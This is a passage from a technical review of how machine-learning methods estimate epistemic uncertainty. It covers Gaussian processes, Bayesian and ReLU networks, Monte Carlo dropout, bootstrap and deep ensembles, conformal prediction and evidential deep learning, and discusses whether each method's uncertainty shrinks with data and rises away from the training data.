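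The proof starts from the ideal parameter setting, where all hypotheses agree and mutual information is therefore zero. Two technical conditions ensure that it stays near zero when the parameters are slightly off. Small changes in the parameters must have small effects on every hypothesis, and no hypothesis may give any outcome more than a fixed multiple of that outcome's average probability across hypotheses. An ensemble of ten equally weighted networks meets the second condition with a multiple of ten, because each network has a weight of one tenth in the average. A companion theorem shows that average entropy converges to the true entropy of the outcome. It needs a further continuity condition, because two distributions of a continuous quantity can be almost identical and still have very different entropies.

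The theorem gives no convergence rate, and its most doubtful assumption is that training converges to a single parameter setting. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. Many parameter settings therefore represent the same function, and training need not settle on any particular one.

However, the parameters don't have to converge to meet the requirement, as long as the data identify the predictions. Suppose a model predicts the sum of two unknown constants, $a$ and $b$. Data can determine the sum but not the separate values, so the posterior for $a$ stays wide however much data is collected, while the predictions become arbitrarily precise.

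The model class must also contain the true distribution. As Shaker and Hüllermeier noted, more data lead a learner only to the best hypothesis in its class. If a prior excludes every probability of heads below 0.6 and the coin is fair, the posterior concentrates at 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, its standard deviation is about 0.002, compared with 0.016 under a uniform prior, so the learner that excluded the true probability is more confident than the one that didn't.

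The query must lie in the support of the training distribution, or the model's assumptions must connect it to inputs that do. Otherwise, the data may never constrain the prediction there. The examples must also bring new information. If the model treats a thousand copies of one record as independent, its posterior will shrink as much as it would with a thousand separate records, even though the copies add no information.

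### One input or the average

The theorem concerns a single fixed input, but experiments usually report an average over many test inputs. Suppose one coin accounts for 99 per cent of the tosses and 99 per cent of the test questions, and a second coin accounts for the rest. After 1,000 tosses in total, the rare coin has had about ten, and mutual information is 0.0005 for the common coin and 0.040 for the rare one. The average is 0.0009, about 1/44 of the rare coin's value.

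With infinitely many coins, the uncertainty about each coin can vanish as tosses accumulate without ever being small for all coins at once. Suppose each toss uses coin $k$ with probability $1/2^k$. The number of tosses of each coin grows without limit, so the uncertainty about each coin goes to zero, and so does the average. But after any finite number of tosses, some coins are still untossed, with a mutual information of 0.193. A model can therefore be asymptotically consistent at every input even though, at every stage of training, it has learned nothing about some inputs.

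Continuous inputs slow the decay, because a learner has to pool labels from nearby points. Suppose it averages the roughly $nh^d$ labels within a neighbourhood of width $h$ in a space of $d$ features. The neighbourhood has to shrink so that the average approaches the value at the centre, but slowly enough that the number of labels inside it keeps growing. If the probabilities change at a bounded rate, the best compromise is a width of about $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which leaves about $n^{2/(d+2)}$ labels. With one feature, mutual information then falls as $n^{-2/3}$. With ten, it falls as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. A model with a few parameters avoids this slowdown only because somebody assumed the form of the relationship in advance.

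### Evidence from trained networks

Kendall and Gal tested the expectation in 2017 by training networks on a quarter, half and all of two small image datasets. Make3D has 400 training images with measured distances, and the network estimated the distance at each pixel. CamVid has 367 training images of road scenes, and the network assigned each pixel to a class. They measured epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times (here 50), switching off randomly chosen units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

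| Training data | Distance: aleatoric variance | Distance: epistemic variance | Road scenes: aleatoric entropy | Road scenes: epistemic variance (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |

Epistemic uncertainty fell at every step, as A1 requires, but more slowly than in a regular model, where quadrupling the data would leave a quarter of the variance. Here it left 36 per cent for distances and 69 per cent for road scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed nearly constant for distances, but for road scenes it rose by almost half and then came back down.

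Kendall and Gal concluded that large datasets mostly explain epistemic uncertainty away. Their distance results don't show this, since the epistemic variance was still almost six times the aleatoric variance when they used all the training data. Part of the reason may be that Make3D has no labels beyond 70 metres. They note that these distances dominate the epistemic signal in their example images. More images of the same kind would not supply the missing labels.

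Rosso and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more methods. They trained image classifiers on 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted power laws of the form $N^{-\gamma}$ to the average uncertainty on test images. Power laws fitted dropout, deep ensembles and sampling from an approximate posterior, but the exponent $\gamma$ depended on the method. In a poster on the work, they report that epistemic uncertainty fell fastest for deep ensembles. When they fine-tuned a language model on small text datasets, the exponent was about zero, probably because the vast pre-training data had already determined the model's uncertainty.

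With dropout and sharpness-aware minimization, epistemic uncertainty rose as the training set grew, contrary to A1. Sharpness-aware minimization steers training towards parameter settings where small changes barely affect the loss. Rosso and colleagues suggest that these flatter regions contain a wider variety of functions. If so, the score reflects the choice of optimizer as well as the lack of data.

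These fits don't confirm asymptotic consistency. A power law with a positive decay exponent goes to zero, but four sample sizes that span only a factor of four can't show whether the uncertainty does too. For example, an uncertainty that follows $0.5 + 0.5/r$, where $r$ is the sample size relative to the smallest, never falls below 0.5. Yet over this range it stays within about 5 per cent of the power law $r^{-0.34}$, which goes to zero.

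A small experiment by Rosso and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on between 100 and a million examples of a toy problem, drawing samples from its posterior. Epistemic uncertainty followed a power law across the whole range, while aleatoric uncertainty levelled off. In another toy experiment, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. The approximation's epistemic uncertainty approached the $1/N$ rate whatever the strength of the prior.

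Large networks are far from the conditions behind that rate. ResNet-18, one of the image classifiers in the study, has about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Dividing the number of parameters by $2N$ gives 110 nats, but mutual information over ten classes can't exceed 2.3 nats. Redundant parameters alone wouldn't explain a slow decline. Rosso and colleagues cite Sumio Watanabe's result that the excess loss of models with redundant parameters still falls as $1/n$, with a constant that replaces half the number of parameters. That result assumes exact Bayesian inference and a model class that contains the truth, and neither holds for ordinary networks.

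### Error against a known truth

These experiments all measured the uncertainty that a method reports, whereas Khorasani and colleagues measured how far classifiers' predictions were from the true class probabilities. They trained normalizing flows, which are generative models with computable densities, on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They used the flows to generate synthetic images, whose true class probabilities can be computed with Bayes' rule. The epistemic error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's, averaged over images. In a regular model it would fall as $1/n$, as mutual information and posterior variance do, so its exponent can be compared with theirs.

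| Setting | Exponent | Data needed to halve the uncertainty or error |
|---|---|---|
| Regular model, in theory | 1 | 2 times |
| Distance estimation with dropout, 2017 | 0.74 | 2.6 times |
| Road scenes with dropout, 2017 | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Synthetic animals, ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Synthetic animals, MobileNetV3 | 0.135 | 170 times |
| Synthetic animals, ResNet-50 | 0.039 | 50 million times |
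| Synthetic animals, ConvNeXt and Swin | 0.030 | 10 billion times |

The 2017 and ResNet-18 exponents come from the values at the smallest and largest training sets, and the others are fits by Khorasani and colleagues. The gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two closely related designs, is surprisingly wide, and the paper doesn't explain it. ResNet-18's error fell from 0.160 nats with 100 images to 0.026 with 40,000. The error of a vision transformer without pre-training fell only from 0.131 to 0.117 over the same range. On a harder synthetic dataset with 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt's exponent was 0.003 ± 0.003, and MobileNetV3's error rose sharply in the middle of the range before falling again.

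The paper attributes the flat total loss at large sample sizes to noise, but its figures for the animal images contradict this. The noise contributes only 0.012 nats, less than half of ResNet-18's remaining error and about a tenth of the transformer's. The noise level is also constant by construction, because it depends on the synthetic images and not on the classifier, so the fact that it stays constant is not evidence that a network can estimate aleatoric uncertainty correctly.

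Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, connect the error with the uncertainty that ensembles report. They split the average excess loss of an ensemble's members, meaning the loss above the noise level, into two parts:

$$\text{average excess loss of members} \;=\; \text{spread} \;+\; \text{excess loss of the pooled prediction}.$$

The spread measures how much the members disagree. Errors that all members share remain in the pooled prediction, and comparing members cannot reveal them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the scaling laws of Rosso and colleagues describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

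In ensembles of small character-level language models, disagreement between members changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. It fell more clearly with model size, though slowly, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether more text was still reducing the errors that the members share.

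## Do Bayesian methods, ensembles and conformal prediction meet the requirements?

The Gaussian process is the standard example of a method that meets both requirements, and the formula for its variance shows how. The method starts from a prior over functions. Before any data, the function's value at an input $x$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $k(x,x)$, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After $n$ noisy labels, the variance of the function's value at a new input $x_*$ is

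$$\sigma^2(x_*) \;=\; k(x_*,x_*) \;-\; k_*^{\top}\,(K+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}\,k_* .$$

Here $k_*$ lists the covariances between the new input and the training inputs, and $K$ contains the covariances among the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. The variance depends on the inputs but not on the labels. With a fixed kernel, a surprising label therefore can't increase a Gaussian process's uncertainty, whereas the first tail after ten heads increased the uncertainty about the coin.

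The most common distance-based kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Suppose $\ell = 1$, the noise variance is 1, and all $n$ labels are at $x = 0$. The formula then reduces to

$$\sigma^2(x) \;=\; 1 - \frac{n}{n+1}\,e^{-x^2}.$$

| Labels at 0 | Variance at 0 | Variance at 1 | Variance at 2 | Variance at 3 |
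|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.816 | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.666 | 0.983 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.632 | 0.982 | 0.9999 |

The variance at 0 is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the noise variance stays at 1. The variance at 3 stays almost exactly at its prior value, however many labels there are at 0.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, trace this behaviour to a kernel whose prior variance is the same everywhere and whose covariance depends only on the distance between inputs. The data then reduce the variance by an amount that resembles a kernel density estimate, which adds up a small bump around each training input. The remaining variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the input density. They warn that the density estimate is likely to become much worse as the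 number of input dimensions grows.

Other kernels give very different results. With a length scale of 10 instead of 1, the variance at 3 after 1,000 labels would be 0.087. A linear kernel gives the Bayesian linear regression described earlier, where enough data make the variance arbitrarily small at any distance. D'Angelo and Henning also compared an RBF kernel with a periodic one on data from a periodic function. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error bars), but its variance, unlike the RBF kernel's, didn't show where the data were. They conclude that prior knowledge that improves predictions can reduce uncertainty on OOD inputs.

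Even with the RBF kernel, the variance outside the data doesn't always stay high as labels are added. In the example, the variance at 1 levels off at 0.632 because all the labels are at a single point. If they filled an interval instead, they would eventually determine the function everywhere, because the kernel allows only very smooth functions, whose values on an interval fix the rest. In practice this takes an enormous amount of data. To remove more than half the variance three length scales away from a point, the labels would have to determine the function's value and first nine derivatives at that point. At ten length scales, they would have to determine its value and first hundred derivatives.

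### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network puts the prior on the network's weights $w$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

and the prediction is an average over all weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. Epistemic uncertainty is high where plausible weights give different predictions.

Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the functions that fit the data will differ away from it. D'Angelo and Henning describe a model with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once there is enough data to tell which one is correct, the epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including at inputs far from any label. This model is asymptotically consistent but has no distributional awareness. A neural network can represent far more functions, but its behaviour away from the data still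 depends on which functions have high prior probability, and researchers choose that prior only indirectly, through the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

D'Angelo and Henning studied this prior in very wide networks. With suitable priors on the weights, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, so the posterior can be computed exactly. The kernel depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The RBF kernel works because its prior variance is the same everywhere and its covariance tracks distance, but the ReLU kernel has neither property. On a toy dataset with two clusters, its uncertainty followed the data less closely than the RBF kernel's did. A cosine activation gave nearly the same pattern as the RBF kernel.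 Networks of moderate width behaved like infinitely wide ones.

The problem also appeared with images. D'Angelo and Henning applied exact inference with a ReLU kernel to pairs of handwritten digits. One digit from the test set had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing, even though the training data contained no clothing. Because the inference was exact, a better approximation to the posterior would not have helped.

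### Why ReLU classifiers become more confident with distance

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so far enough along any straight line from the origin, its outputs change at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100 per cent as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit (the number that the sigmoid function converts into a probability) that starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 per unit of distance along some line. The network's confidence is 73 per cent at distance 5 and 99.995 per cent at distance 50, even if all the training data lie within distance 5.

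Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, limit this growth with a Laplace approximation. This method replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance comes from the curvature of the loss around those weights, so a weight has a small variance if changing it slightly would make the fit much worse. Applying the approximation to the last layer alone is cheap and needs no retraining. If $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ are the mean and variance of the logit, the predicted probability is about

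$$\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

Far from the data, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the slope of 0.2 in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2, the confidence is 70 per cent at distance 5 and levels off at about 83 per cent.

Confidence still rises with distance, so total uncertainty falls even though epistemic uncertainty rises. At the decision boundary, where the logit is zero, total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. Far away, it is about 0.44 nats, nearly all of it epistemic, as measured by mutual information. This is because almost every plausible slope gives a near-certain prediction there, but about one in six predicts the opposite class from the rest. The Laplace approximation therefore satisfies distributional awareness here only if the requirement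 is about epistemic uncertainty.

More data also weaken the limit on confidence. In a regular model the standard deviation of the slope falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it to 0.1 and raises the maximum confidence from 83 to 96 per cent. With a hundred times the original amount of data, the maximum is above 99.9999 per cent. The uncertainty about the slope shrinks, and the model applies that slope at any distance, even where there are no data.

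Kristiadi and colleagues used images of random noise, with pixel values multiplied by 100, as inputs far from the training data. On two-class problems built from four image datasets, ordinary networks averaged 98.8 to 100 per cent confidence on this noise. The last-layer approximation lowered this to between 51 and 68 per cent. For one pair of MNIST digits, the AUROC rose from 0.002 to 0.996, but average confidence on real digits also fell, from 99.9 to 79.4 per cent.

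These results are less impressive because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by requiring low confidence on random noise, so the tuning used the same kind of input as the test, apart from its scale. On a more ordinary comparison, CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The method also failed on the ten-class version of MNIST, where average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 was 99.9 per cent and the AUROC was 0.096. A Laplace approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, had an AUROC of 0.973 on the same test.

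A follow-up by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removes the remaining overconfidence far from the data. The variance of a finite ReLU network grows with the square of distance, so the ratio of the mean output to its standard deviation stays constant. The paper adds infinitely many ReLU features as a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of distance. The ratio then falls towards zero, and the predicted probability approaches one half.

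*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, July 2026) reports that Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. It attributes this to common approximations that cover only the region around one good set of weights, although the exact posterior has many such regions. A last-layer approximation also ignores uncertainty in the features from the earlier layers.

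### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, which Kendall and Gal used in their 2017 measurements, is an alternative to sampling from the posterior that takes less computation. Gal and Ghahramani gave it a Bayesian justification in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) by showing that training with dropout in effect minimises the divergence between the distribution of the randomly thinned network's weights and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. But the closest distribution that dropout can produce can still be far from the posterior.

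A network with a single unit shows how the spread produced by dropout can fail to reflect the amount of data. The unit outputs a weight $w$, or zero when dropout switches it off, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Suppose it learns from measurements that average 10. The best weight under squared error is 10, so the output is 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 3. This standard deviation depends only on the dropout rate and the size of the answer, so it is the same for ten measurements as for a million, but it would be 30 if the measurements averaged 100.

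*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a general version of this. Training with dropout at a fixed rate minimises an average loss over the dataset. Duplicating every example leaves the average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of the outputs also stay the same. This is correct if the duplicates are only copies. But a thousand independent tosses with 500 heads form the same dataset as a hundred copies of ten tosses with five heads. Dropout gives the same spread in both cases, although the independent tosses should leave far less uncertainty.

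Osband and colleagues describe their result as somewhat contrived. It means that the spread isn't guaranteed to fall as data are added, but it still can, because new data usually differ from the old and lead to different weights. Dropout's variance fell as Kendall and Gal added training images, though Rosso and colleagues later found cases where it rose. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes the problem to the fixed dropout rate and the fixed variances in the approximating distribution. Learning the rate from the data partly fixes this, but Osband and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

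Dropout is not guaranteed to be distributionally aware either. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because the thinned networks are all slight variations of one trained network.

### The bootstrap and deep ensembles

Deep ensembles avoid that limitation because their members start from different random weights and usually reach quite different solutions. They became the field's standard baseline even though it had not been proved that disagreement among members measures epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025) studied this question in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* using the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits a model to many randomly reweighted versions of the same dataset. The variation among the fits estimates how much the model would have changed with a different sample.

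After five heads in ten coin tosses, Jain and Bates's random weights give a proportion of heads that follows a Beta(5,5) distribution, with a mutual information of 0.048 nats. The Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior, Beta(6,6), gives 0.040 nats. After 1,000 tosses, both give 0.0005 nats. Jain and Bates proved that the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to the bootstrap estimate converges to 1 as data accumulate if the model is regular, includes the true distribution and is fitted by maximum likelihood. Both quantities fall as $1/n$, so the bootstrap is asymptotically consistent under these assumptions.

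The bootstrap is much less reliable with little data. After three heads in three tosses, every reweighted dataset contains only heads, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, whereas the Bayesian estimate is 0.084 nats. Osband and colleagues found the same weakness in agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of a bootstrap ensemble may predict zero reward everywhere, including in places it has never visited.

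Their remedy is to give each member a second network with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Members then agree where there are data and tend to disagree elsewhere, because their fixed networks differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior when random noise is also added to the labels. For deep networks, Osband and colleagues offer experiments but no proof.

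In deep learning, refitting a network gives a different result even when the data stay the same, because of the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Jain and Bates therefore split the bootstrap estimate into two parts:

$$I_{\text{bootstrap}} \;=\; I_{\text{resampling}} \;+\; I_{\text{seeds}}.$$

The first part measures how much predictions vary between datasets, after averaging over networks trained on the same dataset. The second measures how much predictions vary among networks trained on the same dataset. A deep ensemble measures only the second part, using the original dataset.

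They compared the parts on four tasks. For three tasks, they trained ten networks on the original data and ten more on each of ten reweighted versions. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used four networks and four versions. The last column of the table combines their ratios to approximate the ensemble's share of the full bootstrap estimate.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to full estimate |
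|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

The seed part was always the larger one. Deep ensembles also ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate. They still miss a considerable share of it, nearly half for the skin lesions, the smallest dataset.

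The theorem also differs from the experiments in assuming that training always finds the single best set of parameters. Random seeds would then make no difference, and a deep ensemble would report zero epistemic uncertainty at every sample size. In the experiments, however, most of the uncertainty came from the seeds, so the proof that the bootstrap is correct doesn't carry over to deep ensembles. The four tasks differ in size, but Jain and Bates did not vary the amount of data within any of them, so their results don't show whether the uncertainty from seeds shrinks with more data. The scaling experiments described earlier suggest that it often does, but slowly and at a rate that depends on the setting.

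The split also matters when deciding how to respond to a high uncertainty score. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce a prediction's uncertainty more than collecting data would. A hospital that bought more labelled scans because of a high score could therefore be spending money on a problem that it could reduce by averaging more networks.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Averaging more networks can also hide epistemic uncertainty. In the paper on ensembles of ensembles, Kirsch takes several ensembles of $M$ networks each and treats the average prediction of each ensemble as a single model. As $M$ grows, the averages converge to the same prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero, falling roughly as $1/M$ when the differences are small. The networks inside each ensemble still disagree as much as before.

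Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Disagreement between groups on the unfamiliar house numbers fell sharply as the groups grew, but the AUROC declined only slowly. The uncertainty fell without any new training data, so low uncertainty alone doesn't show that a model has learned enough.

This averaging also suggests that Jain and Bates's figures understate the importance of random seeds. Averages over four networks still vary by chance, with about a quarter of the variance of individual networks. This remaining seed noise alone would give a ratio of about 0.25 in the ImageNet row, half of the reported 0.50. With ten networks, it would give 0.10, about half of the CIFAR-10 figure.

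Kirsch suspects a single wide network may behave like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. In ensembles of small networks trained on MNIST, making each network 128 times as wide lowered the average mutual information from 0.228 to 0.110 nats on pictures of clothing and from 0.040 to 0.010 nats on the digits. Accuracy hardly changed, and the wider networks were slightly better at ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, with AUROC rising from 0.824 to 0.848. However, many inputs that had exceeded a fixed threshold for "too uncertain" would now fall below it. Kirsch also recovered some of the hidden disagreement by extracting smaller models from large ones, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

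### The ceiling on an ensemble's mutual information

The number of members also limits how much epistemic uncertainty an ensemble can report. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, proved bounds on the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction. Let $A$ be the average, over outcomes drawn from the pooled prediction, of minus the logarithm of the highest probability that any member gives to that outcome. For $M$ equally weighted members,

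$$A \;\le\; H(\text{average prediction}) \;\le\; A + \log M .$$

The average entropy of the individual members is also at least $A$. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, so it can't exceed $\log M$. The same bound follows from the definition, because mutual information here measures how much the outcome reveals about which member made the prediction, and a choice among $M$ members has entropy $\log M$.

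The mutual information of a five-member ensemble is at most $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, which it reaches if, for example, each member is certain of a different class. With two classes, this limit has no effect, because mutual information can't exceed $\log 2$ anyway. With 1,000 classes, the entropy can be as high as 6.91 nats, and disagreement in a small ensemble can account for only a fraction of that. The limit doesn't conflict with asymptotic consistency, which requires uncertainty to go down. It could weaken distributional awareness, because two inputs at the limit have the same score even if one is much less familiar.

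Aldomà and colleagues argue that this limit helps explain why ensembles are poor at detecting OOD inputs. They trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80 per cent CIFAR-10 images and 20 per cent images of house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images. It was also a worse criterion for rejecting images than aleatoric uncertainty or the highest class probability.

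Weak networks are a more likely explanation than the ceiling, since accuracy was only about 68 per cent. Kirsch's larger networks separated the same two datasets well, with AUROCs of roughly 0.97 to 0.99. The rejection test also counted ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10 images, which aleatoric uncertainty predicts well. The ceiling is unlikely to be the main cause because it makes scores overlap only when many inputs are close to it, and the average mutual information in Kirsch's width experiments was never above 0.23 nats.

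Adding members also can't rule out an error they all share. To catch such errors on unfamiliar inputs, Aldomà and colleagues recommend modelling the input density separately. In their test, adding the true density to the class probability improved the results substantially, but a deployed system would have to estimate the density, with the difficulties described earlier.

### Conformal prediction

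Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of an uncertainty score, and it works with any classifier. Suppose a hospital sets aside 99 labelled scans that the classifier didn't train on. For each scan, the hospital computes a score that is high when the classifier gave the true label a low probability. The 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new scan, the prediction set contains every label that would score at or below the threshold.

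The set contains the true label with at least 90 per cent probability, however bad the classifier is. The proof assumes only that the 99 scans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent probability of being among the lowest 90 (ties can only raise this probability).

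If the new scan comes from a different hospital or shows a different disease, its score may tend to rank near the top, and the argument fails. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. If 95 per cent of patients are adults, the sets could contain the right label for 94 per cent of adults and only 14 per cent of children, and still reach 90 per cent overall.

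The guarantee therefore doesn't imply distributional awareness. A simple version for numerical predictions, which uses the size of the error as the score, gives every input an interval of the same width, however far the input is from the training data. More elaborate versions give some inputs wider intervals, but only if the underlying model already assigns those inputs higher uncertainty.

Valid coverage also does not imply asymptotic consistency. A classifier that ignores its training data can still produce valid prediction sets, but they stay large however much data there is. Set size also does not distinguish noise from ignorance. For a fair coin, a 90 per cent prediction set has to contain both heads and tails, whether the predictor knows the coin is fair or has never seen a toss.

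### How the methods compare

The table compares each method against the two requirements of Carlotti and colleagues. In the first requirement, "uncertainty" means epistemic uncertainty. The second requires convergence to the true probabilities or function values.

| Method | Distributional awareness | Asymptotic consistency | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with an RBF kernel | Yes | Yes, where labels accumulate | The kernel's distance and length scale suit the problem |
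| Bayesian neural network, exact posterior | Depends on the prior over functions | Yes | The model contains the truth and the data determine its predictions |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | Partly, by limiting confidence far away | Yes, for a regular last layer | The features are adequate; more data weaken the limit on confidence |
| Monte Carlo dropout, fixed rate | No guarantee | No guarantee | The dropout rate helps to set the spread |
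| Bootstrap | No guarantee | Yes | The model is regular and contains the truth, and training finds the best fit |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | By design, but not proved for deep networks | Yes, for linear models with normal noise | The random functions differ enough away from the data |
| Deep ensemble | Often, but not guaranteed | No guarantee | Random seeds produce the disagreement, up to $\log M$ |
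| Conformal prediction | No | No | Guarantees average coverage for exchangeable data |

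## Why does uncertainty from evidential networks not shrink with data?

Ensembles, dropout and most Bayesian networks need many runs to produce one uncertainty estimate. Evidential deep learning needs only one, because the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution directly. This makes it attractive for systems that must respond quickly, such as cameras in cars. But training labels indicate only how often each class occurs, not how wide the Dirichlet distribution should be. The loss function therefore has to determine the width, and the usual losses give the same width regardless of how many examples the network is trained on.

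### The evidential loss

For $K$ classes, the last layer of an evidential network outputs $K$ positive numbers, which serve as the Dirichlet parameters. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse. Outputs of (8, 1, 1) give a cat a probability of 0.8 with a vacuity of 0.3, and outputs of (80, 10, 10) give the same probability with a vacuity of 0.03. An ordinary classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't favour one over the other. Evidential losses instead score the whole distribution $Q$. A common one, for an example with label $y$, is

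$$\ell(Q, y) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\log \theta_y\big]}_{\text{fit}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0)\big)}_{\text{pull towards the prior}} .$$

The first term, the log loss averaged over $Q$, is small when $Q$ concentrates on vectors that give the observed label a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and a prior with parameters $\alpha_0$. The prior is usually flat, with every parameter equal to 1, so this term is zero when $Q$ is also flat and grows as $Q$ narrows. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$ before training.

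Shen, Ryu and colleagues showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that several methods share this loss, even though their inventors justified it differently. They include belief matching, which came from variational inference, and Posterior Networks, which came from a general theory of updating beliefs. Prior Networks also train on OOD inputs, with the flat prior as the target, but the rest of the loss in their later version is the same. The original EDL, from 2018, uses squared error instead of the log loss.

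### The optimum

Suppose a network sees many examples with the same input $x$, whose true class probabilities are $\eta(x)$. Averaging the loss over the labels, dividing by $\lambda$ and writing $\nu$ for $1/\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\ell(Q,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q(\theta)}{\prod_k \theta_k^{\,\alpha_{0,k}-1+\nu\eta_k(x)}}\right] + \text{constant}.$$

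Apart from a constant factor, the product in the denominator is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_0 + \nu\eta(x)$. The whole expression is therefore the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and that distribution, plus a constant. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible output is

$$Q^*(x) \;=\; \mathrm{Dir}\big(\alpha_0 + \nu\,\eta(x)\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

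Shen and colleagues prove this for a network that can represent any target and reaches the global minimum of the loss on the full data distribution. The formula doesn't include the sample size. With a flat prior, the parameters sum to $K + 1/\lambda$, so vacuity is $K/(K + 1/\lambda)$. For ten classes, vacuity is $10/20 = 0.5$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $10/110 \approx 0.09$ at $\lambda = 0.01$.

The total is the same with very little data. For a single example, the observed label replaces $\eta(x)$, and the optimum adds all of $\nu$ to the parameter for that label. With $\lambda = 0.1$, one toss that lands heads gives Beta(11,1), which a Bayesian with a uniform prior would reach only after ten heads in a row. A million tosses of a fair coin give about Beta(6,6), which the same Bayesian would reach after five heads in ten tosses. In effect, the network always reports the uncertainty of somebody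 who has seen $1/\lambda$ labels. This constant underlies the proof by Carlotti and colleagues that the developer fixes the reported uncertainty in advance.

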